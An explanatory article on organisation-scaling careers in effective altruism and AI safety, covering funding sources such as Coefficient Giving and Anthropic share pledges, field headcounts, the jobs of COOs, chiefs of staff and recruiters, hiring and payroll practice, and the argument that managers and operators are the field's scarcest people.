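# Scaling organisations as a career in effective altruism and AI safety

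## The organisations, their money and their growth

Organisation-scaling work is the management, operations, recruiting and programme work that lets an organisation take on more staff, money and projects without losing quality. Operations means the work that keeps an organisation running, such as finance, hiring processes, legal compliance, offices, events and internal systems. Some people in effective altruism and AI safety, two overlapping communities of charities, funders and researchers, regard organisation-scaling as one of the most useful careers. The careers charity 80,000 Hours sets out this view in its 2026 review, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*. It rates the path "Recommended", meaning that it may be the best way for someone well suited to it to have a social impact.

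80,000 Hours estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have multiplied their staff by five to ten and their revenue by more than thirty since 2023. It argues that organisations working on the risks of AI will have to grow at a similar pace. Some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on the problem in the coming years. To use that money well, the organisations must hire and direct many more people, but they struggle to find the chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, recruiting leads and programme managers they need to do so. 80,000 Hours recommends this career mainly to people who have already run teams or complex projects and who also know a good deal about AI safety. It is also an employer in this market, so it has experienced the difficulty itself and stands to gain from more applicants.

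Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out which uses of money and working time do the most good, and act on what they find. Many of them give at least a tenth of their income to charity. Their main causes are global health, farmed animal welfare, and preventing catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or an AI disaster. The movement lost a major donor in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and charities that had counted on grants from the FTX Foundation did not get them. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

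AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The worst cases people in the field consider include human extinction. Technical researchers study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, understand what happens inside them, and test them for dangerous abilities. Other people in the field work on laws, standards, company policies and public advocacy. Effective altruists supplied much of the early money and many of the early staff, but many people in AI safety, especially academics, are not part of the movement.

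Research nonprofits in AI safety include METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research. MATS and Kairos run training programmes for people who want to enter the field. Policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI study what governments and companies should do, and funders such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy pay for much of this work. Companies like Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have safety teams, but these can usually rely on their parent company for payroll, lawyers and recruiters. The case for organisation-scaling work therefore applies mostly to independent organisations, which have to build these things themselves.

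### The money

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety research in 2025, worth $157 million in total, compared with $46 million the year before. By May 2026 its AI teams expected to grant around $1 billion that year from Good Ventures alone, about as much as the whole organisation gave to all causes in 2025.

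That last figure needs some care, because the chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned in the March letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. He said some teams would spend their scarce time helping to create new organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. The $1 billion also covers all AI grants, while the $157 million covers technical research only. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a somewhat better baseline of $168 million in 2024 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (attracting and training people). From that baseline, $1 billion would still be a sixfold rise in two years.

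Larger sums may follow from Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, many of whose staff have ties to effective altruism. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) priced its first public sale of shares at $83 each, and trading began the next day. Those shares can reach charities through three channels, which Canelakes (2026) described in *'Voluntary, revocable'*:

| Channel | Estimated value | When the money can move |
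|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable yet |
| Staff pledges, plus one to three matching shares from the company for each share pledged | $23 billion, plus $53 billion in matches, at $95 a share | For most holders, after a lock-up of up to 180 days |
| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion at $83 a share | After a lock-up of up to 365 days |

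Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The founders have not decided who will receive the money, and Anthropic described their pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Staff may prefer to fund malaria nets, animal welfare or political campaigns. But even a small share would matter. One per cent of the staff pledges, before any match, is $230 million, which is more than Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants for 2025.

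The values also change quickly. In March 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, a third of the November figure. The shares then fell from $97.17 at the end of their first day to $87.64 two trading days later. Some organisations will also refuse part of the money. METR told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies or their executives, because it has to judge those companies' models impartially.

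For an organisation planning to hire, when money arrives matters as much as how much arrives. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Money that then goes into donor-advised funds, from which donors make grants when they choose, may take longer still to reach a working charity. An organisation that expands in late 2026 because of the share sale is therefore hiring before the money arrives. The head of one animal charity told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on a single funder, and a fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce what many donors could give at the same time.

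### Headcounts

Several organisations are already growing fast. In summer 2025 80,000 Hours had 35 staff, ten of them full-time in operations. By June 2026 it was hiring people to help it grow from about 55 staff to about 100, according to its advert on the *Opportunities Board*, a jobs page for effective altruism. Kairos had three people in January 2026, and later that year it announced that it had raised $50 million and would start several new programmes and teams. MATS ran its first cohort with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By March 2026, according to Coefficient Giving, it had a few dozen staff and was running several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows.

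Coefficient Giving planned about 70 hires for 2026. To manage them, it recruited a head of people who had helped the charity GiveDirectly grow from 250 staff to 950, an almost pure case of hiring for experience of scaling. 80,000 Hours also knows of an AI safety nonprofit, which it does not name, that intends to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. These examples are skewed towards growth because organisations advertise their expansion but have little reason to publicise staying small.

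*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 full-time staff across the whole AI safety field in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 worked at technical organisations and 500 at non-technical ones, mainly in policy, governance and advocacy. The split is by type of organisation, so a recruiter at a technical research group counts as technical. The figures don't show how many people in the field do organisation-scaling work.

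The total is rough because it is based on visits to websites and guesses about how much of each organisation's work concerns AI safety. Apart Research also appears twice in the technical table. Commenters objected that the count misses academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and that it includes too many staff from institutes with broader interests. 80,000 Hours, Kairos and the training charity BlueDot Impact are on neither list, so the total leaves out some of the organisations that employ the most generalists.

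The tables show how small most of these groups are. Of the 70 technical entries, 39 have five people or fewer. Only five have thirty or more, and three of those are a government institute and the safety teams of two companies. Some of the small entries are university groups, or single researchers who may never want to employ anybody. Still, few independent AI safety organisations have yet grown in the way that advocates of scaling want many of them to. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, nearly five times the estimate for the whole field.

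### What changes between five people and thirty

Five people can run an organisation by talking. Everyone knows what everyone else is doing, the founder takes part in every important decision, and a question about pay or holidays takes a minute to settle. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five people, 435 for thirty and 4,950 for a hundred. Five people can easily keep up with each other, but in the larger groups somebody has to decide which pairs need to talk.

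Once an organisation has about 30 staff, the founder can no longer manage everyone. If one manager can look after about seven people, the organisation needs at least four managers, and each of them needs to know which decisions they may take alone. It also needs a written pay policy, because people doing similar work will eventually compare salaries. New staff did not hear the conversations in which the founders settled their priorities, so someone has to write those priorities down. If an organisation grows from 40 staff to 80 in a year, at least half of its staff at the end will have joined during that year.

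Much of the work is noticing when a small annoyance has become a regular one. 80,000 Hours' *Organisation building*, a guide to the skills involved, gives the example of a colleague asking for access to a document. In a team of five, somebody grants it, but in a larger team the same request arrives every day, and it is better to change how the organisation names and shares its files so that nobody has to ask. A staff handbook similarly takes time to write, but staff can then find answers in it whether they have ten questions or a thousand.

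Organisations also need different kinds of people as they grow. According to 80,000 Hours, those with fewer than 50 employees tend to hire people who can cover several functions, while larger ones have a greater need for specialists. This shift was beginning at 80,000 Hours itself when it had 35 staff and advertised for several operations generalists, but also for a specialist in IT security and data privacy. Thirty employees is a convenient marker rather than a measured threshold. It comes from 80,000 Hours' description of a top candidate as someone who has led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30, or from 30 to 100.

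Every rule these systems add about who approves what slows some decisions, and Coefficient Giving openly worries about becoming too bureaucratic to change course. Its remedies include giving junior staff more authority and shortening the approval process for low-risk grants. Designing and maintaining these remedies is also part of the work of scaling an organisation.

### The field's vocabulary and the dispute

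People in the field divide operations into hard and soft. *Hard ops* are specialist functions such as payroll, accounting and law, which an organisation can often buy from an outside firm with no knowledge of AI. *Soft ops* are functions that depend heavily on judgement, such as running a fellowship or deciding whom to recruit. *Generalist* is shorthand for non-research staff in management, operations, recruiting and programme roles. Some of these staff dislike the word because managing forty people or running a conference is itself a specialism.

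Employers in AI safety often reject experienced applicants for lacking *context*, meaning working knowledge of the field, its organisations and their disagreements. For example, a finance director needs some context to draw up a budget, because the right level of reserves depends on whether the organisation expects its most important years to be the next three or the next twenty. *Mission alignment* means caring about the organisation's purpose, and a person can have it without having context, and vice versa. "Alignment" on its own is a technical term in this field for making AI systems do what their developers intend.

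A *bottleneck* is the input whose shortage limits output, so that a little more of it helps more than a little more of anything else. It can be equipment as well as people. Pollard reported that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, spent months looking for what would stop it from growing quickly. Recipients need a mobile phone to receive the transfers, so the charity raised investment to build up a supply of cheap ones. A role can also be hard to fill without being a bottleneck. An organisation may search for a year for a chief of staff and find, after hiring one, that it really lacked a good project to spend its money on.

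People disagree about what holds these organisations back and whether they should grow so fast. 80,000 Hours and many leaders in the field believe that experienced managers and operators are the scarcest people, so adding one helps more than adding another researcher. Others think growth depends more on factors such as founders, grantmakers, senior researchers or ideas worth funding. A third group says employers turn away capable applicants by demanding too much context and relying on personal connections. A fourth thinks fast growth does harm, and that many organisations would achieve more by growing slowly or staying small.

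## What the work consists of

Job titles are a poor guide to what these people do. Tanya Singh joined the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at Oxford University, as a temporary administrator. Within a year she was executive assistant to its director, Nick Bostrom, and was also running recruitment, reporting to donors and planning an office move. She told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in the podcast interview *Tanya Singh on ending the operations management bottleneck in effective altruism*, that for five or six months she was almost the only operations person for about 20 staff. This was unplanned; her colleagues moved to other jobs, and she took over as much of their work as she could. In a small organisation, two or three people often share all the jobs described below, which gradually become separate as the organisation grows.

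### The jobs

A chief operating officer (COO) helps the chief executive decide what the organisation will do, then works out what people, money and procedures that requires. The COO decides, for example, whether a new team needs its own manager, how to set pay, and how much legal risk to accept when a foreign researcher needs a visa. This work produces a management structure, a budget and a hiring process that other people can use without asking the COO. One expert told 80,000 Hours that the job resembles strategy consulting, except that the COO stays to carry out the advice. Singh said that the chief executive thinks about where the organisation should be in several years, while the COO moves it there step by step as the plan keeps changing.

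In a team of ten, the COO may personally run a hiring round or a conference, although 80,000 Hours finds that staff or outside consultants almost always handle payroll and tax. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016) appointed Malo Bourgon as COO, it expected Bourgon to take over much of the hands-on work. In a larger organisation, the COO mostly manages the people who do that work, often through a director of operations.

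A chief of staff works for one leader and tries to help them use their time more productively. Some work across everything the leader does, sitting in on most meetings, answering the inbox and following up decisions. Others take over one part of the leader's job, such as managing several employees or running a hiring round. One chief of staff told 80,000 Hours that leading an important hiring round and drafting public statements mattered mainly because it left the chief executive free for more urgent strategy. The job only works if everyone knows which decisions the chief of staff may take alone, and if the leader rarely reverses them.

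As organisations grow, leaders below the chief executive also get chiefs of staff. 80,000 Hours wanted one for its director of operations in 2026, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Chief of Staff (Operations Team)*. The operations team had 15 people and was due to pass 20. The new chief of staff would run its quarterly and annual planning, lead special projects and help people in finance, law, recruiting and technology work together. Coefficient Giving said in a recent advert that hiring chiefs of staff had helped relieve a shortage of leadership time in its catastrophic risks division.

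A recruiting lead decides where to look for candidates and works out with the new hire's future manager how to assess them. This requires some knowledge of the organisation's work, because a candidate can have excellent qualifications and still disagree with its whole approach. Recruiters also refer strong runners-up to other organisations, which takes little effort and may save another organisation a search.

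Recruiting work splits into specialised roles early in an organisation's growth. The funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, advertised for a *Recruiting Coordinator* when it had about 50 staff and planned to more than double. By 2026 it was recruiting separately for pipeline development (finding future candidates) and for managing hiring rounds, headhunting and recruiting operations. Smaller organisations can instead use the headhunting service run by 80,000 Hours, in which an AI system draws up a first list from a database of more than 16,000 people and a human refines it. The service ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter of 2026, according to De Santis, who coordinated 80,000 Hours' job adverts that August. Roughly half of the people employers hired after such searches had never been in the database, so 80,000 Hours was looking for someone to lead the database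 and find the missing candidates.

Programme managers run fellowships, courses, workshops and conferences. They decide what the programme is for, whom to admit and how to judge whether it worked. In *Operations in AI Safety*, Zijdel (2025) lists a year's work as programme and operations manager at Catalyze Impact, which helps people to found AI safety organisations. The list includes interviewing applicants, working out how to match co-founders, writing a handbook, dealing with the venue, reimbursing travel and chasing participants to fill in feedback surveys. In a bigger organisation, different people select the participants and book their rooms.

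An event can matter a lot if it brings the right people together. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who worked with Singh's institute, thought that a Puerto Rico conference on AI safety had probably done more than any recent piece of research. He gave this view in *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, an older 80,000 Hours guide based largely on a 2017 survey and conversations with 12 people in the field. This is one insider's impression, and nobody knows what the participants would have done without the conference.

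A research manager helps researchers finish good work. The manager agrees goals with them, reviews drafts, arranges computing power or contractors, and introduces them to people working on similar problems. Often the manager helps most by narrowing a vague question to one that a researcher can answer in three months, or by saying that a project has failed. Research managers need to understand the research, but not as deeply as the people doing it. At first the founder does all this, but a training programme with dozens of fellows needs several research managers, each supporting a group. Some of them come from research. One MATS co-director told the podcast Into AI Safety that research had involved too little contact with people.

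Operations specialists run a single function, such as finance, recruitment or information security. They take over functions that generalists cover in a small organisation, often, as Zijdel notes, in entry-level posts. In its 2026 hiring round, for example, the charity evaluator GiveWell advertised separate posts in grants administration, people operations, recruitment, technology and "AI enablement", as well as a chief of staff for the COO's office.

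### Running a hiring round

A hiring round begins with the recruiter and the future manager setting criteria. They write down what the new person should have achieved after a year, then which abilities that requires and which of them the person could learn on the job. If they skip this step, they may discover at the final interview that one of them wanted an experienced administrator and the other a future chief executive. The criteria also specify how much familiarity with the field to require, which people in the field disagree about.

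The next step is outreach. *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) describes in unusual detail how one employer, Coefficient Giving, does it. The organisation advertises on several job boards, searches LinkedIn, and asks well-connected people for names. It pays $5,000 to anyone who recommends a person it hires. People can also fill in a form with their details before a suitable job exists, and its recruiters reviewed more than 2,500 of these forms within a year. During 2025 the recruiters attended conferences in Nigeria, Mexico, Brazil and India to meet people who might never have thought of working for a funder.

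The work also includes reviewing applications. Coefficient Giving's staff read every application themselves so that they don't lose a good candidate whose CV lacks some keyword. At Catalyze Impact, Zijdel built one system to track each applicant's progress and another to score applications, test tasks and interviews. Such systems let reviewers compare the fortieth applicant with the third without relying on memory, and they prevent applicants from waiting months because someone forgot to reply.

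The next stage at Coefficient Giving is usually a paid work test. The graders don't know whose test they are reading. A test may take an applicant five hours, and grading all the tests in a round may take a week. Some applicants withdraw when they see the task, which Coefficient Giving considers a good result because they have learned early that they would dislike the job. Language models have made writing ability harder to assess, so the organisation's recruiters now look for tasks that require judgement in complicated situations, and have started experimenting with video.

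Good hiring tests closely resemble the job. In an online question session with seven operations staff (Bernath, Fukui, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021, *AMA*), one recommended giving candidates a set of rules for recording payments, a list of payments full of mistakes to correct, and some new payments to enter. This tests whether someone can follow unfamiliar rules accurately, which is much of bookkeeping. The same person found writing tasks about the organisation least useful, because outsiders don't yet know enough about it to write well.

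Interviews come after the test, when only a few candidates remain. They can show how someone responds to an objection or explains a past failure, and they let the candidate question their future manager. Singh also recommended a trial of one or two months wherever possible, mainly to see how the candidate takes feedback. A trial that long suits someone between jobs better than someone who would have to resign to take part.

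The employer then checks references and makes an offer that states the pay, the start date and the new person's manager. If the new person needs a visa, the start date may depend on it. Onboarding begins before the first day, because someone has to prepare the contract, accounts and equipment. A useful plan for the first month lists documents to read, colleagues to meet and one real task to finish.

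Singh's institute sometimes ran a full hiring round and hired nobody, which wasted everyone's time. She concluded that an employer should have at least three to five applicants it would be excited to hire. That makes outreach more important than it looks, because careful grading can't make up for a lack of strong applicants.

### Paying everyone on time

A small organisation can do most of its work a day late without much harm, but it has to pay salaries on time. 80,000 Hours says a finance system needs to be close to 100 per cent reliable.

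The system starts with a budget that shows what the organisation expects to receive and spend each month, because an organisation can have enough money for the year and still run out of cash partway through. Suppose a research group has $400,000 in the bank at the start of March, spends $150,000 a month, and expects a grant of $1.2 million in June. It will have $100,000 left at the end of April and will be $50,000 short in May. If someone notices this in January, they can ask the funder to pay earlier, rather than having to tell the staff in the middle of May that the money is running out.

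The next decision is how much spending each person may approve. A team leader might approve purchases up to $1,000, the COO up to $20,000, and the chief executive anything larger. A different person should make the payment, so that nobody can both approve and send money to themselves. Wiblin told Singh about an organisation whose operations staff had noticed someone embezzling. If they hadn't stopped it, he said, the organisation would have run out of money and closed.

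Payroll deadlines have to be worked out backwards from payday. If salaries must arrive on the 28th, managers might have to report new starters, pay rises and unpaid leave by the 18th, so that the payroll firm has all changes by the 20th and the COO can approve the total on the 25th. Each date needs a named person and a deputy. Afterwards, a bookkeeper compares the bank statement with the organisation's records and investigates any payment that appears in only one of them. An outside accountant handles the annual accounts and tax, and an auditor checks them. Organisations can buy most of this help, although 80,000 Hours has seen several struggle to find even a good bookkeeper.

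Staff also have to use the system. If one researcher keeps emailing receipts, the operations team must run the old method alongside the new one. Bernath and colleagues suggested writing short instructions for how the organisation uses the software, rather than just sending people the software company's manual, and waiting to teach each person until the new system is useful to them. For example, someone who wants their train fare back will usually agree to spend five minutes learning how to claim it. Good accounting software also records who changed each entry and when, which one of the group described as a lifesaver on the few occasions it had mattered.

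Accurate accounts help an organisation make decisions as well as pay its bills. Tara Mac Aulay, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, volunteered at the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. She told Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission* that the center had neglected its bookkeeping and had little idea what its workshops cost. It therefore couldn't tell whether it was spending its money well.

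### Setting up management

The simplest part of a management system is a list of who reports to whom. Each person should have one manager who agrees priorities with them, hears about their problems and reviews their pay. Researchers often take advice from several senior colleagues, which works well unless two of them want different things in the same week. In that case, the manager on the list decides.

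Managers then need to turn the organisation's plans into goals. "Improve our evaluations" is too vague for anyone to know when they have finished. With a goal such as "Publish a test of whether models can copy themselves by the end of June, with results for four models", a researcher knows what to do and the manager can see in May that the work is behind schedule. Many organisations set such goals every quarter and discuss them in a weekly meeting between each person and their manager. 80,000 Hours similarly describes good delegation as setting a clear goal, staying involved during the work, giving feedback and holding the person responsible for the result.

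Feedback has to be frequent to be useful. If a manager waits until the annual review to tell a researcher that their drafts are unclear, the researcher may write ten more unclear drafts in the meantime. Formal reviews are better for questions that need a wider view, such as promotion. At the Centre for Effective Altruism, Mac Aulay talked to all the staff to agree on a list of values, then used them in hiring and in reviews that included colleagues' comments. One value was "best argument wins", which meant anyone could propose a project or object to one, whatever their rank. She found that the list made it easier to praise or correct people, because she could refer to something they had all accepted. Wiblin agreed that effective altruist organisations mostly lived up to "best argument wins", but thought people still took senior colleagues' ideas more seriously.

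Besides the pay policy and the organisation's priorities, somebody should write down who is responsible for what, and how to do any task that would stop if one employee left. Large organisations also leave some of this unwritten. Coefficient Giving's 2026 advert for a *Partnerships Operations Lead* describes processes for working with donors as "currently ad hoc or living in people's heads". The person hired would have to structure these processes, including those for vetting donors and protecting their privacy.

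Too many documents and meetings can also get in the way. Singh thought an organisation with too many operations people might do even worse than one with too few, because every decision would go through several people. In 2018 neither she nor Wiblin knew of an effective altruist organisation with this problem.

### An illustration: from 8 staff to 40 in two years

This invented example shows how the jobs fit together. A founder leads an AI safety research group of eight people and has money to reach 40 in two years. The group must add 32 people, or four every three months, even if nobody leaves.

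| Staff | New job | What breaks if it comes late | What the founder stops doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (start) | Operations generalist | Researchers book their own travel and wait for their expenses | Paying invoices and ordering equipment |
| 12 (month 3) | Chief operating officer | The founder negotiates every salary separately, and colleagues discover the differences | Designing contracts, pay and hiring |
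| 16 (month 6) | Research manager | Junior researchers wait weeks for comments, and weak projects continue | Supervising junior projects every week |
| 20 (month 9) | Recruiting lead | Researchers spend their time grading tests, and good applicants take other offers | Reading applications and holding first interviews |
| 24 (month 12) | Programme manager for a new fellowship | Fellows arrive before they have mentors or desks | Running events and choosing every participant |
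| 28 (month 15) | Chief of staff | Decisions wait in the founder's inbox | Drafting routine messages and chasing decisions |
| 32 (month 18) | Finance specialist, people specialist and second research manager | Budgets go out of date and visas lapse | Approving ordinary spending |

A recruiting lead can be worthwhile even for a group of 20, because without one, most of the time spent on hiring comes out of research. Suppose 200 people apply for each position. Reading their applications at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. Thirty applicants take a work test, and two graders each spend 45 minutes on every test, which adds 45 hours. Two interviewers each spend an hour and a half, including notes, on each of eight finalists, which adds 24 hours. Planning, scheduling and references take another 15, bringing the total to about 100 hours per hire. At that rate, 32 hires take 3,200 hours, or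 80 working weeks of 40 hours.

The group also needs more managers. If each manager has seven people, the founder can manage everyone at the start, but a staff of 40 needs at least five managers besides the founder. Some will be researchers who have never managed anyone, and the COO will have to teach them or find someone who can.

The founder also has to look for people before the need is obvious. If a search takes three months and a new chief of staff needs three more to become useful, the founder must start looking six months ahead. At this rate of growth, the group will add eight people in that time, so if it will need a chief of staff at 28 people, it should start looking at 20, when the founder's inbox may still seem manageable.

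By the end the group has nine people in these jobs and about 30 doing research. The founder still chooses the research direction, talks to the main funders, makes the most senior hires and settles disagreements that nobody else can. Other groups might hire differently. One that runs no fellowship doesn't need a programme manager, and a founder who enjoys management but is tired of research might hire a research director before a COO. Each of the nine salaries could have paid for a researcher, so the plan makes sense only if the 30 researchers get more done because of the nine other staff.

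### Doing tasks and making them unnecessary

Coefficient Giving's *Operations Coordinator/Associate* advert divides the work by rank. A coordinator sorts incoming questions, supports events and manages calendars, while an associate looks for lasting solutions to common problems, such as software that lets people book meetings themselves.

Mac Aulay's best example comes from a Melbourne hospital where she worked as a junior pharmacist. Whenever a ward ran out of a drug, a pharmacist had to stop work and fetch it. She worked out that these errands took up 30 per cent of the pharmacists' time. The hospital topped up its drug cabinets according to fixed minimum and maximum quantities, whatever the day or season. She linked admissions to the pharmacy's records so that she could predict which drugs each ward would need and put them there beforehand. This eliminated many of the errands, whereas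 a faster pharmacist would only have shortened them. By her own calculation, the change saved the hospital $8 million through fewer expired drugs, fines and days in hospital. She didn't know how well the method worked at the six or so other hospitals that tried it.

Singh looked for tasks that she could do without thinking. Once she knew every step, she tried to write a script, pay an outside firm or leave instructions that anyone could follow. For example, a script might cut a 15-minute task to two minutes. If the script takes five hours to write, it starts to save time after about 23 uses, and if it takes two hours, after about ten. Wiblin objected that automated systems often break after a few months, so the true number is higher. Still, this work saves more time in a growing organisation because each task is repeated more often. A script for a task done once a month for one person may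 never make up the time spent writing it, but it would do so within weeks if the task had to be done for 40 people.

Singh also pointed out that an employee of a small institute can't redesign the forms and procedures of a university or a visa office. She called following such procedures "administration", and kept "operations" for work where a person can change how things are done. Her institute needed both, because Oxford University's staff had limited time to process the institute's new hires.

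According to 80,000 Hours, MIRI's operations team made it possible for researchers to spend more than 95 per cent of their working time on research. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain how this was measured, but the figure illustrates what such a team tries to achieve. MIRI's *Malo Bourgon* page credits Bourgon with helping to introduce many of the institute's systems and processes. Bourgon also applied the principle of freeing up colleagues' time to careers, saying that everybody at MIRI tried to "eat" their superior's job. Bourgon took over as much as possible from the executive director, while the office manager tried to take over Bourgon's work.

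Designing a system is often easier than getting people to follow it. Mac Aulay learned this in Bhutan, where she tried to make chemotherapy safer at a hospital whose staff often miscalculated doses. With American cancer doctors, she introduced a checklist and a rule that two people must check each calculation. One day the staff used the checklist and noticed that a senior doctor had prescribed a lethal dose for a six-year-old boy. They didn't feel able to contradict the doctor, so they prepared the drug anyway. Mac Aulay destroyed the first bag, and they made another. She got the dose corrected in time, but she left after six months believing that she had failed. Few research groups face such high stakes, but a spending limit or a hiring rule fails in the same way if nobody dares to apply it to the founder.

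### What the work asks of a person

Employers ask for reliability above all. Carrick Flynn, who worked at Singh's institute, told 80,000 Hours that he would take ten slow, steady people over one fast worker who leaves tasks unfinished, because a manager who has to check whether a task is done hasn't fully delegated it. 80,000 Hours also looks for people who notice problems without prompting, learn unfamiliar rules quickly and stay calm when a visa or venue falls through. Staff also have to refuse some requests while staying on good terms with the colleagues who made them.

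Mac Aulay and Zijdel differ somewhat on how organised a person must be to do this work. Mac Aulay says that she is neither very organised nor attentive to detail, and that initiative and creative problem-solving matter more. Zijdel agrees that people need not be naturally organised but insists that they must be good at using systems such as checklists and task software. The answer probably depends on the post. A COO with poor attention to detail can hire someone to check the figures, but the person who runs payroll is responsible for checking them.

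The same people may deal with a broken door, a legal question and a five-year plan in one afternoon. Singh enjoyed this variety on most days, but about once a month her attention was so divided that she felt unable to do anything. Zijdel advises operations staff to schedule at most 80 per cent of their time, because something unexpected will take up the rest. One of the staff who answered questions with Bernath had heard complaints that turnover was high, that senior people found the job too stressful and that junior people found it boring.

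Much of the work is also invisible. Zijdel observes that nobody praises a correct food order, but everybody hears about the guest with a dietary restriction who had only breadsticks to eat. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that research brings more recognition, especially outside the organisation, and that many decisions in these jobs are mundane. Mac Aulay expected low status when she joined the Centre for Effective Altruism, but her colleagues thanked her constantly because she made their work easier. Such respect is mostly confined to the organisation, however. A COO whose main achievement was preventing problems may find it harder to demonstrate this to the next employer than a researcher who can show a paper.

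Pay is good by charity standards. The table combines the 80,000 Hours adverts described above with two from Coefficient Giving, one on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Senior Operations Associate, Office of the Chief Executive Officer* page and one that Coefficient Giving posted in February 2026.

| Post in 2026 | Employer | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Chief of staff, operations team | 80,000 Hours | £93,000–121,000 in London; $116,000–170,000 in the US |
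| Talent database lead | 80,000 Hours | £112,000–130,000 in London |
| Headhunting associate or specialist | 80,000 Hours | £84,000–109,000 in London |
| Senior operations associate, chief executive's office | Coefficient Giving | $155,500 |
| Grants associate | Coefficient Giving | $123,000 |

Both employers are large and well funded, so these figures are a poor guide to a five-person group funded by a single grant. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people with the experience it wants could often earn more elsewhere. Its advisers sometimes suggest treating the job as an "impact sabbatical", a few years at lower pay before returning to the private sector.

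Promotion can be fast. Mac Aulay rose from COO to chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism in about two years. Flynn joined Singh's institute as an office manager on a three-week contract, and about two years later he was assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. He warned that he had a strong CV and that his route was unusual. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh started as a project manager at the same institute and became executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

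Malo Bourgon joined MIRI as an analyst in 2012, became COO in 2016 and later became chief executive. By then, Bourgon wrote, about seven years as COO had already involved many of a senior leader's duties. According to MIRI, Alex Vermeer, the new COO, had likewise been running the operations team for some time. Both promotions mostly recognised work the person was already doing.

80,000 Hours and the organisations chose to tell these success stories, which don't show how many assistants stayed assistants or left. Several also come from years when the organisations were small and growing quickly, which kept creating senior posts. Organisations still have a reason to promote from within. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy, and a junior employee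 who sees those leaders make decisions every week has had a chance to learn how. Moving from operations into research is much harder, and 80,000 Hours advises aspiring researchers not to start in operations.

Junior staff may also lack someone to learn from. Singh warned in 2018 that people new to operations often learned from a colleague with only two more years of experience, and that the field offered no practice in running an organisation of a thousand people. Even a successful promotion can require new habits. Mac Aulay spent two years as COO trying to find out what everyone wanted and help them get it. When she became chief executive, she had to choose a direction herself, sometimes against those same people's wishes.

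## The case that managers and operators are the scarcest people

To use a grant well, someone has to hire staff, give them goals and notice when a project is failing. 80,000 Hours and Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, think managers and operators are the scarcest people in AI safety because the field's money and ideas are growing faster than the number of people who can do this work. Neav Topaz and co-authors at Kairos and at Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley, have published the most detailed defence of this view.

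### How one manager could add more than one researcher

The argument begins with useful work that nobody is doing. Topaz and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, believe that the field has more good technical and policy ideas than it has the coordination or political support to carry out. In a December 2025 appeal, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving said that perhaps most activities that would help have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive too few promising applications. Managers can't supply a government's political will, but fellowships and conferences can't happen without somebody to run them.

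Funders also describe people as scarcer than money. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving had more promising grants than it could assess, and wrote, "Our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding." It was hiring at least ten people, mostly grantmakers and the rest senior generalists, so managers and operators were only part of what it lacked.

A missing manager can prevent an organisation from hiring researchers. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, suggests that one good head of operations might allow an organisation to take on several more researchers. Suppose a group can afford four more but has nobody to arrange their hiring, contracts and visas. If it takes a year to find a head of operations, the group loses up to four researcher-years of work. The loss would usually be smaller, because the founder or an outside firm could do some of the operations work in the meantime.

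A manager can also make the existing researchers more productive. In a group of 20, a manager who raises everyone's output by 5 per cent, equivalent to saving each person two hours in a 40-hour week, adds as much as one more average researcher. In a group of five, the same manager would have to save each person a full day a week. In general, the gain has to exceed 1/*n* in a group of *n* researchers for the manager to add more than another researcher would, so the argument is stronger for large teams. A manager can also reduce output. Adding two hours of pointless meetings to everyone's week would take away one researcher's worth of work from the group of 20.

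The comparison also depends on how good the next researcher would be. Topaz and colleagues think additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially those outside the top 10 per cent. If the next researcher would be half as productive as the average one, a manager in the group of 20 needs to save each person only an hour a week to add as much as that researcher would.

A chief of staff at a funder could have a larger effect still. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had six people in late 2025 and made about $150 million in grants a year, according to its *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*. If a chief of staff made that team 10 per cent faster, it could assess another $15 million of grants each year. The value would depend on whether the extra grants were any good.

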